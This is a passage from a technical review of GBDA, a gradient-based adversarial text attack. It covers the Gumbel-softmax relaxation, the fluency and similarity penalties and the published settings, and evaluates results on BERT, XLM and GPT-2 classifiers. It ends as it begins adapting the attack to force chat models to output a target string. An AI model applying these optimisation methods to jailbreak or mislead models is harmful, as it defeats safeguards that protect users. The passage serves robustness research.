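For a one-hot vector, this is the token's ordinary embedding; otherwise, it is a blend of token embeddings. The rest of the network needs no modification, because its layers can process any vectors of the right length. A small change in a probability makes a small change in the blend, so the loss now has a useful gradient with respect to every entry in the row.

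### Gumbel noise and temperature

GBDA adds random noise so that each input to the model resembles a draw from the probabilities. If the attack fed in the probabilities directly, the model would only receive the average of each row, which may look nothing like the tokens the attack later draws.

The method starts with the Gumbel-max trick for sampling tokens. For each token $j$ at position $i$, it takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes $g_{i,j} = -\log(-\log u)$, which is a draw from the Gumbel distribution. It adds this noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The chance of picking token $j$ is then exactly $(\pi_i)_j$. The noise doesn't depend on the scores, so the randomness no longer blocks the gradient. Picking the highest total still does, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the points where the winner changes, where it is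 undefined (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016, *The Concrete Distribution*).

Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues independently found the same solution, which is to replace that step with a softmax:

$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp\bigl((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\bigr)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\bigl((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\bigr)}$$

The result $\tilde\pi_i$ is a soft sample, a list of weights that add up to 1. The temperature $T > 0$ controls how evenly it spreads them. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "good", "fine" and "bad", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the noise happens to be −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, the totals are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the exact method picks "fine". The soft sample depends on the temperature:

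| Temperature | Weight on "good" | Weight on "fine" | Weight on "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Dividing all the totals by $T$ doesn't change their order, so the same token has the largest weight at every temperature. Maddison and colleagues prove that the probability of a token having the largest weight in a soft sample is exactly that token's probability. The highest-weighted tokens in GBDA's soft samples therefore follow the same distribution as the real texts it draws later. The soft samples are distorted because the other tokens keep some weight.

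A lower temperature reduces this distortion, but the gradients then vary more from sample to sample. Jang and colleagues usually started at a high temperature and lowered it during training. GBDA's released code, Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, instead leaves the temperature at 1, the default for the PyTorch function it calls, *torch.nn.functional.gumbel_softmax*.

With a large vocabulary, soft samples still blend many tokens at a temperature of 1. At a starting score of 12, the original token has the largest weight in 84% of soft samples, but its weight is typically only about 0.4. The other 30,521 tokens also receive noise, and their small weights add up to the rest. Raising the starting score to 15 raises the original token's typical weight to about 0.93.

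Putting the soft samples into the expected loss gives the quantity that GBDA can minimise by gradient descent:

$$\min_{\Theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi \sim \tilde P_\Theta}\, \ell(e(\tilde\pi), y; h)$$

$\tilde P_\Theta$ is the distribution of the soft samples, and $e(\tilde\pi)$ is the sequence of their mixed embeddings. This formula defines a different function from the expected loss, though the two look much alike, and the guarantee about the best discrete text doesn't apply to it.

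### The relaxation gap

Suppose there is only one position and two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and let the loss be the square of the embedding. Both tokens then have a loss of 1, so no table can produce real text with a lower loss. But the midpoint between the two embeddings is 0, where the loss is also 0. Gradient descent on the blend would move toward this midpoint, and the attacker would then have to choose one of the tokens, which returns the loss to 1. The relaxation gap is this difference between the loss at the continuous solution and the loss at the real tokens taken from it.

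Gumbel noise shrinks the gap because it keeps most soft samples away from the midpoint. If the two tokens have equal scores, the average losses are as follows:

| What the model receives | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The even blend, without noise | 0 |
| Soft samples at temperature 1 | 0.33 |
| Soft samples at temperature 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Real tokens | 1 |

At GBDA's temperature of 1, equal scores for the two tokens still give a much lower fitted loss than a clear choice of either one. The fitted loss could fall from almost 1 to 0.33 without any benefit to the attacker.

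The gap arises because the loss is curved between the tokens. If it were linear in the embedding, the loss of the blend would equal the average loss of the tokens. If it curved the other way, the blend would have a higher loss than that average, so choosing the better token could only help. More generally, *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves that rounding yes-or-no variables one at a time never makes the result worse if the relaxed loss is concave in each variable, meaning that it never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. The paper also proves that every function of yes-or-no inputs has such a relaxation, but the one it constructs is the multilinear function itself, which is hard to build into a neural network. Nothing makes a transformer's loss concave in the token weights,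 so GBDA has no such guarantee.

Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, plotted the gap for attacks on BERT, averaged over nine film reviews. They compared GBDA with a simpler attack that optimises the same loss without Gumbel noise and then converts all positions to real tokens at once. The simpler attack reached the lowest loss of all during fitting, but its loss rose sharply on conversion. GBDA's loss didn't fall as far, but it rose much less on conversion. On AG News, the simpler attack left BERT with 43.7% accuracy, compared with 12.9% for GBDA, although GBDA also had the advantage of drawing texts repeatedly until one worked. The plot supports the use of Gumbel noise, but nine reviews are too few to show how large the gap usually is, and a result for BERT may not hold for larger models.

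The gap can be even larger for methods that optimise embeddings freely, without keeping them to weighted averages of real tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that an optimised embedding is often so far from any real token that moving it to the nearest one removes its effect.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) draws on GBDA's continuous approach in its theory of paraphrase attacks, but it keeps the set of texts discrete and treats the continuous space only as an approximation near the original text. Replacing even one token is a large step in embedding space, so the approximation may not hold that far from the original.

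### The fluency penalty

Where the earlier word-swap attacks filter out unsuitable words, GBDA allows every token and uses its two penalties to make unsuitable ones costly.

For the penalty on unnatural wording, Guo and colleagues use a causal language model, one that predicts each token from those before it. If $p(z_i \mid z_1 \dots z_{i-1})$ is the probability that the language model gives token $z_i$, the negative log-likelihood of a text is

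$$\text{NLL}(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid z_1 \dots z_{i-1})$$

It is low for fluent text and high for text with unlikely words. Because GBDA has weights at each position and not a single token, Guo and colleagues extend it to

$$\text{NLL}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, \log p\bigl(j \mid e(\pi_1) \dots e(\pi_{i-1})\bigr)$$

Suppose the language model gives "good" a probability of 0.5 after "the food was", and "fine" a probability of 0.1. If a row puts a weight of 0.7 on "good" and 0.3 on "fine", its penalty is −0.7 log 0.5 − 0.3 log 0.1, or about 1.18. Moving all the weight to "good" would reduce it to 0.69. The penalty therefore pulls each row towards the most likely token in its context. However, the earlier positions are weighted averages too, so the language model's input is also a blend of tokens.

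The released code averages the penalty over positions, while the formula sums it. For a 20-token text, the same weight therefore makes the penalty about a twentieth as large as in the formula.

The language model must have the same tokenizer as the target, because column $j$ of the matrix has to represent the same token in both models. To attack GPT-2, Guo and colleagues used the original GPT-2 as the language model. BERT isn't a causal language model, so to attack it, they trained one on Wikipedia text with BERT's tokenizer.

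In one example, GBDA attacked a news report about Turkey's talks with the European Commission. Without the fluency penalty, it produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the penalty, it produced "eurozone Union" and "accession talks with Barcelona". The second version uses real words in a grammatical sentence but changes the facts, so fluency alone doesn't preserve the meaning.

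### The similarity penalty

The second penalty measures how far the meaning has moved, using BERTScore, a similarity measure for generated text. A language model computes a vector for every token in the original text, $u_1 \dots u_n$, and in the new text, $v_1 \dots v_m$. These are contextual embeddings, taken from the model's layers after it has read the surrounding words, so the vector for "bank" in a text about rivers differs from the one in a text about loans. BERTScore then finds the closest match in the new text for each original token:

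$$R(x, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{j} \, u_i^\top v_j$$

The code scales the vectors to the same length, so that the product $u_i^\top v_j$ is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and lower for others. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that occur in few documents. For GBDA, Guo and colleagues replace $z$ with the soft sample and define the penalty as

$$\rho(x, \tilde\pi) = 1 - R(x, \tilde\pi)$$

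This penalty is more flexible than a list of synonyms because it depends on the whole sentence. It heavily penalizes a change to a rare word such as a name, but it gives a common word such as "no" a low weight, even though replacing "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The penalty may therefore do little to prevent edits such as GBDA's change from "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value".

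### The full objective

The three parts together give the function that GBDA minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi \sim \tilde P_\Theta} \Bigl[ \ell(e(\tilde\pi), y; h) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\, \rho(x, \tilde\pi) \Bigr]$$

The constants $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ set how heavily the objective penalizes unnatural wording and changed meaning, respectively. With $\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 20$, an edit that lowers the BERTScore by 0.1 adds 2 to the objective, so it lowers the total only if the margin loss and the weighted fluency penalty together fall by more than 2. With $\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 200$, the same edit adds 20. Guo and colleagues call such penalties soft constraints.

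Once the wrong label leads by $\kappa$, the margin loss has no gradient and only the penalties act on the scores. They move the text back towards fluency and its original meaning until the lead falls below $\kappa$ again. A larger $\kappa$ makes the real texts more likely to fool the classifier despite the relaxation gap, but the penalties can then do less to preserve fluency and meaning.

### Fitting the scores

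GBDA uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent that chooses a separate step size for each number it adjusts. In each iteration, the attack does the following:

1. It draws ten soft samples of the whole text, each with fresh Gumbel noise.
2. It passes their mixed embeddings through the target model and the language model, and averages the objective over the ten.
3. It computes the gradient with respect to every score in $\Theta$ and lets Adam update the scores.

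Over 100 iterations, GBDA runs 1,000 soft samples forwards and backwards through the models. Guo and colleagues report that the attack takes about 20 seconds per adversarial text in total, similar to BERT-Attack, which needs no backward passes but searches less efficiently.

The gradient for a single score shows how GBDA compares with the token-substitution methods. Let $d_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed embedding at position $i$, and let $s_k = e(k)^\top d_i$. By the chain rule,

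$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Theta_{i,k}} = \frac{(\tilde\pi_i)_k}{T} \Bigl( s_k - \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\tilde\pi_i)_j \, s_j \Bigr)$$

The number $s_k$ is the same linear estimate that HotFlip and GCG use to rank tokens, but GBDA computes it at a blend of tokens instead of a real one. Gradient descent raises the score of token $k$ if its estimate is below the weighted average for that position, and lowers it otherwise. HotFlip uses its estimate to switch to a new token in one step, while GBDA shifts the weights a little, computes new estimates, and repeats this 100 times.

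The factor $(\tilde\pi_i)_k$ makes the gradient tiny for unlikely tokens. At a starting score of 12, each alternative has a probability of about five in a million, so ordinary gradient descent would hardly change its score. Adam largely removes this problem because it divides each step by the recent size of that score's gradient. With a learning rate of 0.3, even a score with a tiny gradient can move by up to about 0.3 per iteration, as long as the gradient keeps the same direction. If the original token's score falls by 0.3 per iteration and a replacement's rises by 0.3, closing a gap of 15 takes about 25 iterations. A replacement that does better in only some soft samples takes longer, and 100 iterations may not be enough.

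The table gives the published settings. The temperature comes from the code.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate for Adam | 0.3 |
| Soft samples per iteration | 10 |
| Iterations | 100 |
| Starting score of the original token, $C$ | 12 or 15 |
| Fluency weight, $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ | 1 |
| Similarity weight, $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ | 20 to 200 |
| Margin, $\kappa$ | 3, 5 or 10 |
| Temperature, $T$ | 1 |
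| Real texts drawn from the final table | Up to 100 |

Guo and colleagues chose the similarity weight and the margin by testing several values on separate data. The script's default similarity weight is 1, so anyone who runs it without changing that option gets a much weaker constraint on meaning than the paper describes.

The code also freezes some rows of the matrix by setting their gradients to zero. These include the rows for the first and last positions, where BERT's tokenizer puts special markers. In tasks with two sentences, the code freezes the rows for one sentence and attacks the other.

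### Drawing real texts and checking them

After fitting, GBDA draws real tokens from $P_\Theta$ and runs the target model on the resulting text. It stops at the first text that the model misclassifies, or after 100 draws. This step is necessary because a low value of $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't ensure that any particular text works, due to the relaxation gap.

Drawing many samples also lets the attack succeed when most of them fail. If each draw has a 5% chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one of 100 draws does so is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Even at 1% per draw, the chance is 63%. A table with a poor average loss can still produce a successful attack. But this works only if the attacker can check each text against the target, and the first text to succeed isn't necessarily the most natural one. Guo and colleagues say that one could also reject unnatural texts, but they checked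 only for misclassification.

Some later methods that use the Gumbel-softmax don't sample their final text. *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that read both images and text, fits a similar table of token scores for its text, then takes the most probable token at each position. This produces a single text, which saves queries but loses the benefit of repeated attempts.

A text that passes the check is adversarial, at least in the sense that the model gets it wrong, however inaccurate the relaxation was. Failure is harder to interpret, because 100 unsuccessful draws don't show that no adversarial text exists. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a similar asymmetry for searches through a finite set of paraphrases, where failure is informative only if the set covers the possible paraphrases closely enough.

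Drawing each position independently causes another problem. Suppose changing "red car" to either "blue van" or "old bus" would work. If the table gives each of the four new words a probability of one half, then half of the samples will be "blue bus" or "old van", which may not work. Avoiding these mixtures requires concentrating the probability on one pair.

### Re-tokenisation

GBDA works entirely with tokens, but most systems take ordinary text and run their own tokenizer on it. The attack therefore has to join its tokens into text, which the tokenizer may split differently. Guo and colleagues give the example of the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". The model then receives tokens with different embeddings from the ones used in the attack.

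Guo and colleagues found that this was rare, with a token error rate of about 2%. The code counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, then divides by the sequence's length. The share of texts with at least one error can be much higher. If the errors were independent, it would be about a third for 20-token texts, but it is probably lower because errors come in groups, as in "juicy", where both tokens change.

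The errors made little difference to the attack's success, and the published accuracy figures account for them. The code converts each sampled text to a string and tokenizes it again before passing it to the classifier. Guo and colleagues suggest avoiding the errors by sampling until retokenizing the text gives the same tokens. No term in the objective directly favours such texts, but the fluency penalty probably helps, since splits like "jui" and "cy" are rare in the normally tokenized text used to train language models.

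### Replacements only, and a very large matrix

Guo and colleagues name two limitations of GBDA. The first is that it can only replace tokens. The matrix has a fixed number of rows, so the new text has exactly as many tokens as the original, and they see no simple way to add insertions or deletions. This can make the results less natural. In one of their examples, GBDA changed a sentence beginning "There isn't a fair representation" to "There isn also a fair representation". Deleting "n't" would have given a grammatical sentence, but GBDA could only replace it.

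The second limitation is that the matrix is excessively large, given that most successful attacks change only a few tokens. With BERT's vocabulary, a 20-token text needs 610,440 scores. The code cuts texts off at 256 tokens, so a text can need up to 7.8 million scores, and the ten soft samples in each iteration can contain up to 78 million weights. Guo and colleagues thought future work might reduce the number of scores without weakening the attack.

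## Experiments on text classifiers and with human readers

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on classifiers built from the transformers GPT-2, BERT and XLM, which handles both English and German. The attack reduced accuracy to below 10% in most cases. However, some edits change the correct answer as well as the classifier's, so not every changed answer is a mistake.

### Accuracy before and after the attack

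The experiment used five datasets. The classifier sorts articles by topic in DBPedia and AG News, and labels reviews as positive or negative in Yelp and IMDB. For each sentence pair in MNLI, it predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GBDA edited only one sentence of each pair at a time.

For each task, Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test inputs. An input counted towards the accuracy after the attack only if none of the 100 texts drawn from its table of probabilities fooled the classifier.

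They also measured how similar the altered texts were to the originals, using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a passage into a single vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The table shows the percentage accuracy before and after the attack, with the similarity in brackets.

| Task | BERT | XLM | GPT-2 |
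|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2 → 7.1 (0.80) | 99.1 → 7.6 (0.80) | 99.2 → 5.2 (0.91) |
| AG News | 95.1 → 3.5 (0.80) | 94.4 → 5.4 (0.87) | 94.8 → 6.6 (0.90) |
| Yelp | 97.3 → 4.4 (0.94) | 96.3 → 3.4 (0.93) | 97.8 → 2.9 (0.94) |
| IMDB | 93.0 → 1.8 (0.96) | 87.6 → 0.1 (0.97) | 93.8 → 7.6 (0.98) |
| MNLI, second sentence edited | 84.6 → 5.5 (0.82) | 76.9 → 5.4 (0.84) | 81.7 → 2.8 (0.82) |
| MNLI, first sentence edited | 84.6 → 11.3 (0.86) | 76.9 → 13.1 (0.86) | 81.7 → 11.0 (0.88) |

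Accuracy stayed above 10% only when GBDA edited the first sentence of an MNLI pair. This may be because the second sentence is the claim the classifier has to judge, so editing one word there can more easily change the answer.

These figures come from the version that Guo and colleagues published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. For BERT, their preprint instead reports 2.5% on AG News, 3.0% on IMDB and 4.7% on Yelp. The changes go in both directions and don't affect the overall conclusion. When GBDA attacked XLM by editing the second sentence of MNLI pairs, the preprint reported an accuracy of 1.3% with a similarity of 0.74, while the published version reports 5.4% with 0.84. Keeping the text closer to the original seems to have made the attack a little weaker.

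Guo and colleagues ran GBDA and three word-swap attacks against BERT. On all three datasets below, GBDA left BERT with the lowest accuracy and kept the altered text most similar to the original.

| Attack on BERT | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 3.5 (0.80) | 4.4 (0.94) | 1.8 (0.96) |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6 (0.63) | 5.1 (0.77) | 11.4 (0.86) |
| TextFooler | 12.6 (0.57) | 6.6 (0.74) | 13.6 (0.86) |
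| BAE | 13.0 (0.75) | 12.0 (0.90) | 24.0 (0.95) |

The comparison is uneven. GBDA had access to BERT's gradients, while the other attacks had only its output scores. Each attack also has its own rules about which edits are acceptable, so the table can't show how much of GBDA's advantage comes from its search and how much from looser rules.

### Reruns by other researchers

Two other groups ran GBDA against BERT while testing their own attacks, and both got less impressive results. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used SST-2, a dataset of short passages from film reviews. GBDA succeeded on 85.7% of inputs, about the same as BERT-Attack (86.4%) and BAE (86.6%). The paper's own attack, also called TextGrad, succeeded on 93.5%. It uses gradients too, but takes its candidate words from a language model.

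They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. GBDA's texts had a perplexity of 314, compared with 411 for BERT-Attack and 287 for BAE. So GBDA's texts were more fluent than BERT-Attack's, but BAE, which doesn't use gradients, did slightly better on both measures.

GBDA did better against a version of BERT that Hou and colleagues had trained to resist TextFooler. TextFooler's success rate fell from 82.8% to 43.6% on this model, but GBDA's fell only to 79.7%, the second highest after TextGrad's. Training against one kind of word swap evidently gave little protection against GBDA, which can choose from the whole vocabulary.

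In the second rerun, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GBDA succeeded on only 42% of AG News inputs, as reported in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Guo and colleagues' accuracies imply a success rate of about 96%. BERT-Attack and BAE also did far worse in the rerun, with 30% and 17%, where Guo and colleagues' figures imply 89% and 86%. Different settings therefore probably explain much of the gap. GBDA's texts in the rerun had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.80 in the 2021 paper, which suggests that the attack changed the texts less. On MNLI, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a success rate of about 98%, but with a similarity of only 0.73.

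The reruns also cast doubt on Guo and colleagues' claim that GBDA, at about 20 seconds per text, is as fast as BERT-Attack. Hou and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 1.7 for BERT-Attack, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 13.9 and 5.6 on AG News. GBDA was faster than Guo and colleagues reported, but it took two to seven times as long as BERT-Attack.

### Removing the fluency penalty

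To test the fluency penalty, Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2 on AG News with and without it, keeping all other settings the same. They reported the result only as sample texts, such as altered versions of a news report about Turkey's accession talks. The classifier labelled the original report "World" with 99% confidence. It labelled both altered versions "Business", with 100% confidence when the attack used the penalty and 77% when it did not.

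Guo and colleagues give no accuracy or fluency scores for this comparison, so we can't tell how often non-words such as "accessrage" appear without the penalty, or whether preventing them makes the attack less successful. It probably does somewhat, since the penalty steers the search away from texts that would otherwise have the lowest loss.

### Can readers spot the altered text?

Guo and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, to test how noticeable the edits were. Each worker saw two passages, an unaltered Yelp review and one that GBDA or BAE had altered to fool BERT, and had 10 seconds to pick the altered one. To take part, workers needed more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and they had to get three easy practice examples right.

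Over more than 3,000 judgements, workers picked out GBDA's text 76.06% of the time and BAE's 78.04% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't notice the alteration, they noticed it in about 52% of GBDA's texts and 56% of BAE's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that both attacks make detectable changes, and workers often noticed them even with a 10-second limit.

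The GBDA paper describes its attack as slightly less perceptible than BAE, but the difference was only two percentage points. If each attack accounted for half of 3,000 judgements, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about three points. It is safer to say that GBDA's texts were about as noticeable as BAE's and fooled BERT more often. BERT's accuracy on Yelp was 4.4% after GBDA and 12.0% after BAE.

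The workers never had to say whether a review was positive or negative, so the study doesn't show whether the edits changed the correct label. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" is nearly impossible to spot because both versions read naturally, but it reverses the label. An attack can therefore do well in this kind of test if its sentences are fluent, even when they change the review's meaning.

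### Whether the correct answer changed

Guo and colleagues show three successful attacks on MNLI and say the attacks preserve most of the original meaning. In at least two of the three, the classifier's new answer looks reasonable.

One edit changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value". The pair's first sentence states that pesticide concentrations should not exceed the US environmental agency's criteria values "where available", and the second is about the maximum concentration in water. After the edit, the classifier labelled the second sentence as following from the first. Criteria that may or may not be available are at least compatible with values that vary, so a careful reader might choose "follows" or "neither", but not "contradicts".

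Another is the ungrammatical "There isn also a fair representation". The first sentence of that pair describes steps to make a programme's board reflect its community, and the classifier originally labelled the pair a contradiction. A reader could easily take the edited sentence to mean that there *is* fair representation. On that reading, it is defensible for the classifier to change its label to say that the sentences neither agree nor conflict.

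The third edit is harder to judge. In a sentence about a man "lost in loops of worry", GBDA changed "worry" to "hell", and the classifier no longer labeled the sentence as following from one about his circles of worry. Someone who reads "hell" as a figure of speech would probably say that it still follows.

Guo and colleagues point out that when GBDA replaced "no" with "varying" and "worry" with "hell", it kept the same part of speech, although no rule required this. Keeping the part of speech helps the sentence sound natural but does not help preserve its meaning.

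GBDA's edits made the news story about Turkey false, but it is still recognisably about international politics, so "Business" is probably the wrong label. Many facts in a text can change without affecting its topic, while the relation between two sentences may depend on one short word. GBDA's results on AG News and DBPedia are therefore better evidence of real mistakes than its results on MNLI. Reviews fall in between, since many words can change without affecting the sentiment but a few can reverse it.

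### Why sentence similarity misses such changes

USE scores are mostly high for these attacks because most of the words stay the same. The second sentence about pesticides has 11 words, and GBDA changed only one. Suppose an encoder added up one vector per word, with all the vectors equal in length and at right angles to each other. The original and altered sentences would share 10 of their 11 vectors, giving a cosine of 10/11, or about 0.91. The score would be the same whether "no" became "varying", "any" or "purple". Real encoders are more sophisticated but have a similar weakness.

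Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, showed with AG News texts that high USE similarity doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved. They substituted different kinds of words, including synonyms, antonyms and random words, at one to ten of the positions that TextFooler had changed. Antonyms reduced the similarity by about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, it stayed above roughly 0.80, close to the cut-off of 0.85 or lower that many attacks use. GBDA's average similarity of 0.80 against BERT on AG News is therefore weak evidence that the meaning survived.

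The similarity score also depends on the length of the text. Changing one word alters the vector for a long film review much less than the vector for a single sentence, which may partly explain why GBDA's highest similarity scores are on IMDB.

GBDA doesn't optimise the USE score directly, but its own similarity penalty can fail in a similar way, because it also rewards unchanged words.

### Human studies of word-swap attacks

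Other researchers have asked people about meaning and labels, but for attacks other than GBDA. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied TextFooler and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that the researchers set for an acceptable attack.

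Human ratings of similarity depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high ratings to pairs that share many words, even when the meanings differ. Human ratings can therefore have the same weakness as sentence encoders.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. They required greater similarity between each word and its replacement and between the original and altered sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The attack mostly failed under these rules. The sentence similarity threshold was 0.98, which isn't comparable with GBDA's USE scores because it applies to a different encoder.

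| Dataset | TextFooler's success, original rules | Success, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on individual word swaps had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed only that rule, the attack success rate on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing only the sentence-level rule raised it to 22.9%. GBDA uses penalties instead of a firm limit of this kind.

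Morris and colleagues also showed why a success rate is a poor measure of a search's quality. TextFooler's reported results were better than GeneticAttack's because its rules were looser. When both searches followed the same rules, GeneticAttack did slightly better. Guo and colleagues didn't make this kind of comparison for GBDA.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is a larger study that looked at labels rather than meaning in general. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered texts came from nine attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE, but not GBDA. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. About 11 percentage points of the 28.14% disagreement on altered texts would be expected even without an attack.

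The average hides large differences between the attacks:

| Texts | Labelled correctly by people | Suspected of being computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

BAE had the second-lowest suspicion rate of the nine attacks, but people labelled its texts correctly only slightly more often than chance. This weakens Guo and colleagues' human study, which used BAE as its only comparison. BAE's texts may be relatively hard to spot because the attack inserts natural-sounding words with a different meaning. Matching BAE on detection is therefore not evidence that GBDA preserves the correct label.

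BAE's 55.4% may overstate the problem, however. Garg and Ramakrishnan's evaluators correctly labelled 84% to 85% of the texts that BAE changed only by replacing words, though Dyrmishi and colleagues count only three people in that evaluation. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts with anywhere from very few to 40% of their words changed, instead of the mixture that each attack normally produces. This probably matters less than it seems, because they found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether people chose the correct label. The lack of correlation also means that changing very few words doesn't guarantee a valid text.

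The two studies' findings on TextFooler can both be true. People in one doubted that its edits preserved the meaning, while people in the other usually still chose the correct label. Changing "excellent food" to "decent food", for example, alters the meaning but leaves the review positive. Guo and colleagues define an adversarial example by whether a typical person would still classify it correctly, which is less demanding than requiring the same meaning. By that definition, Morris and colleagues' stricter rules exclude some valid attacks.

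Smaller studies also disagree. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) evaluated several attacks with automatic measures and human judges, and found that most fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve the original label. *PromptRobust* (2023), which attacked the instructions given to language models, reports that volunteers judged at least 85% of the altered prompts to have the same meaning as the originals. That study had only five volunteers and 100 prompts, and its researchers had first adjusted the attacks to preserve meaning, but it does show that word swaps can preserve meaning when the attacker takes care.

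The closest evidence for gradient-based attacks is about TextGrad. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Hou and colleagues reported that 56.5% of TextGrad's attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. GBDA uses different penalties and has a wider choice of words, so its rate could be higher or lower.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On Yelp, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.3% to 4.4%, so it changed the answer on 92.9% of reviews. Suppose people disagreed with the original label for 28% of those altered texts, the overall average reported by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and each of these counted as a failed attack. BERT's accuracy would then be about 31% instead of 4.4%. With BAE's rate of 45%, it would be about 46%. The attack would look much weaker, but BERT would still make real mistakes on about half of the reviews or more.

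### Preserving labels in attacks on newer classifiers

Recent work pays more attention to whether attacks preserve meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks large language models that classify text from instructions alone, without training on the task. It defines an adversarial example as a sentence that keeps its original meaning but gets the wrong label. Under this definition, GBDA's change from "no" to "varying" would not count as a success.

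Human checks are expensive, so some researchers now use language models as judges. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to assess texts from five word-swap attacks on BERT. The scores for preserved meaning ranged from 61% to 66% on short film reviews and from 73% to 87% on AG News. This fits the idea that word swaps are less likely to change a news story's topic than a review's sentiment. But GPT-4o is itself a language model, so an edit that misleads it might not mislead a person. It also misclassified about a tenth of the original texts.

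The method of choosing words still affects how natural the result looks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares attacks on search systems, models that score the quality of answers, and models that generate text. Swaps guided by gradients, as in HotFlip and GCG, tended to produce nonsense. Swaps suggested by a model trained to fill in missing words were much more readable and still worked. GBDA is meant to combine these benefits by adding a language model's fluency score to a gradient search, but readable swaps of this kind also made BAE's texts unreliable.

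Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, changes single characters instead of replacing words, choosing each edit by its measured effect on the classifier. Against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on 98.5% of inputs with an average of 3.7 character edits, while GBDA succeeded on 42% with an average of 17.8. Charmer also succeeded more than 95% of the time against classifiers built from the chat models Llama 2 and Vicuna. Readers may well notice the typos, but they can usually still understand the text. The low success rates under Morris and colleagues' strict rules therefore reflect how hard it is to find harmless word swaps, and don't show that the classifiers are robust.

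## Trials against instruction-tuned language models

GBDA has mostly failed against chat models, although it overturned most of the classifiers' correct answers in Guo and colleagues' tests. Its reported success rates on chat models range from 0% to 80%, but many of the higher rates come from models that comply with many harmful requests even without an attack.

### What changes when the target is a chat model

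Against instruction-tuned models, GBDA still uses Adam to fit a matrix of scores, with soft samples drawn using Gumbel noise. But the attacker has a different goal, and the search no longer starts from an existing text.

The goal is now to make the model likely to produce a target string $y_1 \dots y_m$. Let $a$ be the fixed text before the attacker's tokens, such as the user's request, and $b$ the fixed text after them, such as the marker that opens the model's reply. GBDA then solves

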